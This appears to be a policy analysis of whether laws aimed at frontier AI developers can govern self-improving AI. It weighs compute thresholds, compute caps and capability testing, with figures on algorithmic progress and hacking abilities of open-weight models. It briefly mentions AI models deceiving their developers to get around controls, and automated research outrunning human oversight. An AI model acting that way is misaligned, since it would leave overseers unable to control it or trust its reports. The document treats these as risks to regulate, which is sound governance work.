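| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Time to fall fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 3x | 3.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability, without distilled models | 6x | 2.2 years |
| MIRI, median | Least training compute for a given benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16x | 1.4 years |
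| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60x | just under 1 year |

Cheaper chips would shorten the wait from 3.6 years to 2.9 if computing per dollar grows by about 1.3x a year, the figure Barnett uses.

The MIRI rows are more relevant to when other developers could match an existing model, since those developers can copy, but they are also the least certain. At Scher's range of 2x to 200x a year, a fiftyfold fall in the compute requirement could take from nine months to 5.6 years. Even so, at every rate in the table, the premise would stop being true before a ten-year law expired.

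The compute requirement might fall more slowly as it approaches small budgets. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume the same rate of progress for training runs of every size, but note that progress may be faster for large runs, which would happen if much of it came from innovations that help more at larger scale.

### Compute for research and for agents

The calculation covers only the final training run. A loop that has to keep producing better models also needs compute for experiments. In Barnett's catalogue, the compute used to develop a new method grew 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued for 3.6 years, this compute would rise about 27-fold while the training requirement fell fiftyfold. Researchers may not need all the compute they use, but there is no evidence that the amount needed for experiments is falling nearly as fast as the training requirement in the table. A follower can skip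 most of these experiments while it copies existing methods, but it has to run its own once it tries to lead.

Running a model also gets cheaper, but more slowly than training one. Scher cites a finding that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a figure that includes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Some of the apparent reduction in training compute is a shift to inference, because newer models reach their scores by reasoning at length. Scher compares two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, but cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

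Whether others can afford the compute depends on how many agents a project needs. In AISI's simulated attack, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, inference costs would hardly hold back a criminal group, but they would be a much greater obstacle to a research project with 100,000 agents. The leading labs can also run more agents as prices fall, so a follower that can afford as many agents in three years as those labs run today may still be far behind.

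### Being ahead, or passing a fixed level

If the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, followers matter less. By the time a second group can train today's best model, the leader has a better one. If the frontier sped up, a constant lag in months would become a larger gap in ability. At twice the current pace, four months would bring as much progress as eight months do now. The compute needed to be first also keeps rising as long as the leaders keep buying chips, so on this view the frontier-only premise may hold for a long time.

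It holds less well if a self-sustaining loop needs some fixed amount of compute and research ability. Followers could then start one too, only later. The leader's head start would protect other people only if somebody used it to prepare.

If the danger lies in a fixed level of ability, a frontier-only rule delays it by roughly the lag between closed and open-weight models. Suppose closed models reach a dangerous level in January and the rule prevents all misuse of them. With a lag of four to ten months, an open-weight model reaches the same level between May and November. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before then. Once the open weights are released, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Hardware is not much of an obstacle for long either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small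 enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

A group might use a self-improvement loop to bring an open-weight model to the dangerous level before any unmodified open-weight model reaches it. Small open-weight models can already improve their own scaffolds, as the Mendel Gödel Machine showed on coding tasks.

Some harmful abilities are already available to developers behind the frontier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. On Epoch AI's index, the model was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

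## Would rules on frontier developers alone be enough?

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had laws aimed at the most advanced AI models. Each law uses training compute to decide which models it covers, so together they show roughly what a frontier-only rule on self-improvement would catch and miss.

### How the laws decide whom they bind

California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. A *large* frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two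 thresholds.

The EU AI Act sets a lower compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | over 10<sup>26</sup> | over $500 million for the heavier duties | in effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10<sup>26</sup> | the same | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
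| Illinois SB 315 | over 10<sup>26</sup> | the same | disclosure statements from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and yearly audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | over 10<sup>25</sup>, or a Commission decision | none | duties since August 2025 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the California date, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms the New York one.

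The definitions and duties in the three state laws do not mention self-improvement or automated AI research. The laws still cover automated research under a broader duty, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Article 51 classifies models by capability and compute, so a model's status does not depend on whether it improves itself.

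In June, Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from automated research and development, as well as from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### Gaps at the frontier itself

The state laws rely on disclosure. They do not limit how fast a company may improve its models, and a company does not have to report accelerating progress in itself as an incident. The "critical safety incidents" it must report generally involve death, injury or very large property damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

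The revenue threshold creates another gap. Suppose a new company raises several billion dollars, trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and uses it only to automate its own AI research. This is close to the textbook case of dangerous self-improvement. But without much revenue, the company is not a large frontier developer, so it doesn't have to have a safety framework or send summaries of internal risks. It must publish a basic transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Until then, its main duties are to report critical incidents and to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

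EU rules may have a similar gap. Their definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Annex XIII*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, this exception could cover a model that a developer uses only to build its next one, though regulators may read the exception more narrowly.

Amodei's proposals from November would close some of these gaps. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess the risks of training models and using them internally. Under his proposals, authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed set limits and safeguards had not kept up.

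His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help build its successors would limit the speed of improvement. A 60-day wait would lengthen a 120-day round of improvement by half, but the same wait would triple the length of a round that automation had cut to 30 days. With a 60-day wait, only about six rounds fit into a year, however fast the AI systems work. A lab could reduce the effect by continuing its research with the previous model. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 rounds a year.

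### Why compute is a rough guide

Compute thresholds can also miss models that are better than the ones they cover. On the rough estimates given earlier, Grok 4 used five times as much compute as the state threshold. GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 both scored higher, but GPT-5 would fall below the state threshold and K2.5 below even the lower European one.

The European Commission can correct such cases by designating a model based on its capabilities or impact. The provider of a model above the threshold can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The state laws have neither procedure.

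In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission said that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. But a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $19 million to $28 million at the prices used earlier, so the category can now include companies far behind the leaders.

Recital 111 of the EU Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says the threshold should change with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It would have to fall to keep covering every model above a fixed level of ability. If training requirements fall threefold a year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years. If the purpose is instead to cover only the leaders, the threshold would have to rise as they train larger models.

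Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to its definition of a frontier model so that it keeps applying to models at the frontier. A model could therefore drop out of coverage without becoming any less dangerous. The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

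### Four loops under these laws

The state laws count the compute for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so an agent that edits only its scaffold adds nothing to the total. Even if the laws counted inference, about 33,000 runs of the Mendel Gödel Machine would fit under the threshold, assuming each used 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the upper estimate for its SWE-bench run.

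Compute used for retraining counts toward the threshold. But in California and New York, a developer qualifies as a frontier developer only if it used the required amount of compute itself, so a group that downloads a large model and fine-tunes it does not seem to inherit the original developer's total.

| Case | What the rules reach | What the loop could achieve | Credible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
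| A frontier lab automates its own research | The lab, though the state laws require disclosure and do not slow the loop | Faster progress, and perhaps runaway progress later | People lose the ability to oversee development; dangerous abilities appear here first |
| A funded start-up runs a self-modifying agent on a rented closed model | The model's developer, but not the start-up | A better coding or research agent, but no better base model | Misuse or accidents, which the provider may notice and stop |
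| A university group repeats a Gödel-machine experiment on a small open-weight model | Nobody | A gain of several points, or much more from a poor starting scaffold | Little from the experiment, though others can reuse the scaffold |
| An open-weight developer trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The developer under EU law, if it supplies the model there, but not under the state laws | Better scaffolds, new training methods and a stronger next model | Users can remove the safeguards and improve the agent, and nobody can recall the weights |

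The developer whose model the start-up rents can monitor what the start-up does and close its account. But if the start-up's agent caused a catastrophic cyberattack, the developer would have to tell officials only after the harm had happened. It would have 15 days after discovering the attack to tell California, and 72 hours after learning of it to tell New York or Illinois.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic AI research, but Illinois has no such exemption. This doesn't affect the university group, because its experiment is far below the threshold. The exemption would matter if a university trained its own frontier model.

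The open-weight developer is the hardest case for a frontier-only rule. Its training run would cost about $170 million to $250 million, so it has far greater resources than the university group, yet it escapes the state laws by 10%. California encourages frontier developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller models, but doesn't ask this of companies with only smaller models.

### How much harm could a loop below the frontier do?

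Runaway progress outside the frontier developers seems unlikely for now. Loops that improve a model's scaffold have tended to level off, and outsiders lack the chips, and probably the models, to sustain a loop that builds better base models. The state laws focus on roughly the right companies for this danger, even if they require too little of them.

Harm from reaching a fixed level of ability is more credible, and the best evidence concerns hacking. In the tests described earlier, AISI and Epoch AI found that open-weight models could carry out part of a simulated attack on a company network and build working attacks on Firefox. Those abilities are serious, but the tests are far from showing that the models could cause a catastrophe as the state laws define it: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

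The gain from a self-improvement loop is harder to estimate. None of the self-modification experiments described earlier measured hacking skill, so any estimate has to come from similar tasks. A loop could plausibly improve hacking a lot, because the agent works with files and tools for a long time and a program can often check whether it succeeded. On coding tasks, the Huxley and Mendel machines added 8 to 10 points to the scores of agents that were already fairly good, though a loop can occasionally add far more, as the Mendel machine did when it gained over 40 points on Polyglot.

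A scaffold can make up for a weaker model, as it did in Weco's optimisation contests. A similar effect in hacking would let attackers with open-weight models catch up sooner. But AISI and Epoch AI presumably tested the models with competent scaffolds, in which case their results already include the easiest gains.

AISI's results also suggest that a loop might help with long attacks. GLM-5.2 was about three months further behind on the long simulated attack than on short hacking tasks, and better scaffolds often help agents keep track of long tasks. If a better scaffold removed all of that extra lag, attackers would gain about three months. But it might remove none of it, because the failures on long tasks could come from the model itself.

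Most of the ability comes from the downloaded model rather than from a self-improvement loop. Criminals can also copy a published scaffold without running a loop themselves. A ban on small-scale self-improvement would therefore remove little of the danger, even if the police could enforce it. Testing powerful models before their developers release the weights would probably do more.

### The case for stopping at the frontier

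A frontier-only rule would cover the developers with the best models, the most chips and the unpublished methods, whose research outsiders know least about. While anyone can read how the Mendel Gödel Machine works, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that the leading labs would grow from thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, mostly AI agents, almost entirely out of public view.

Such a rule is also much easier to enforce, because inspectors can get to know a few companies well. But a million AI chips would make 125,000 eight-chip machines, any of which could carry out an experiment like the Mendel run. A regulator would have to know what people were doing on all of them.

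In his November essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball warns against policies that "pathologize the use of AI to improve AI". Researchers have long used AI this way, and better models could help develop medicines and materials. A broad ban would also obstruct safety work, because companies use AI to monitor agents, strengthen their security and study how models behave.

Ball supports laws that keep people, not AI systems, in practical control of AI development. He would also require the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, undergo audits and disclose worrying incidents of misalignment or lost control, including those that caused no material harm. That disclosure requirement would go further than the state laws. His employer, OpenAI, has an interest in using AI freely for its own research, but he writes in a personal capacity and the duties he supports would apply to OpenAI too.

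His argument is a good reason not to treat every coding assistant as a threat, but a weaker reason to exempt an open-weight developer just below the threshold, whose training run is nothing like ordinary academic research.

### The case for broader limits

If the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, a fixed threshold will eventually exempt someone who can build one. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, therefore examines caps that could apply to everyone. One would limit a group's computation, for example to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a month. Cloud providers or counters built into the chips could enforce it. Another would limit the hardware a group may own, for example to five H100s, with a central registry and chips that can verify their location.

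Even these caps would allow most of the small experiments described earlier. The table compares the monthly allowance with their estimated compute.

| Activity | Approximate FLOP | What 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a month would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | between one run every three months and 140 a month |
| A night of autoresearch | at most 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | one every night |
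| Three rounds of self-training with a 4-billion-parameter model | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10 a month |
| Training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> | one in about 800 years |

The Mendel run would take about six and a half days on five H100s, instead of four days on eight. So strict caps would do little to stop people from improving scaffolds or retraining small models, but they would prevent anyone from training a powerful new base model. They would work better against runaway progress than against the misuse of models people can already download.

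Algorithmic progress would gradually weaken this barrier. A group that used a full year's allowance on one run would have 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the compute needed for a given model falls threefold a year, a model that now takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would fit within that allowance in about six years. If it falls 16-fold a year, the model would fit in less than two and a half years.

Caps might slow that progress by leaving researchers with less compute for experiments. But even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s, would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. If losing half of the innovations halved the rate of progress, the six years would become twelve. The delay could easily be shorter, because either cap would have allowed the Transformer, which may be the most valuable innovation, and researchers would learn to use their compute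 more carefully. It could also be longer, because caps would restrict the failed experiments and later large-scale tests that the catalogue leaves out.

Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and should accompany other measures, such as legal frameworks. He accepts that restricting innovation would delay benefits as well as risks, and thinks some delay is probably worth it. Restrictions on research could cover what caps miss, but they would be hard to write and enforce. A group could develop many useful methods on a single machine and describe them in a short paper. A method that makes training cheaper also works equally well for harmless and harmful models.

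Some members of Congress also want broad limits. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the training, modification and fine-tuning of systems that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The pause would last until a new federal department had set safety rules. It could stop a university from fine-tuning a large downloaded model, which the state laws appear to allow. But by a rough estimate, the Mendel machine's Qwen model took 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, which is far below the threshold.

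The House and Senate versions are both in committee. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January. Amodei opposes going this far. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. A ban based on what a system does, with no size threshold, could cover all four cases in the earlier table. Unless the bill defined self-improvement narrowly, it could make the university group's experiment a crime.

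### Covering models by ability

A law could instead cover open-weight models based on what they can do, as the EU Act already allows in part. AISI's simulated attack cost an estimated $46 per run with GLM-5.2. Even a thorough set of such tests would cost little compared with the $1.9 million to $2.8 million cost of a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A regulator could therefore require hacking tests before the release of models well below today's thresholds, without regulating the researchers who later build agents with those models.

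The tests would need a safety margin, because users can improve an agent after its developer releases the model. If self-improvement typically adds 10 points to a hacking score, a model 8 points below the dangerous level should already count as dangerous. Nobody knows yet whether 10 points is the right margin, but evaluators could find out by running a self-improvement loop on each model before scoring it. Such a law would still not bind a foreign developer that releases its weights online.
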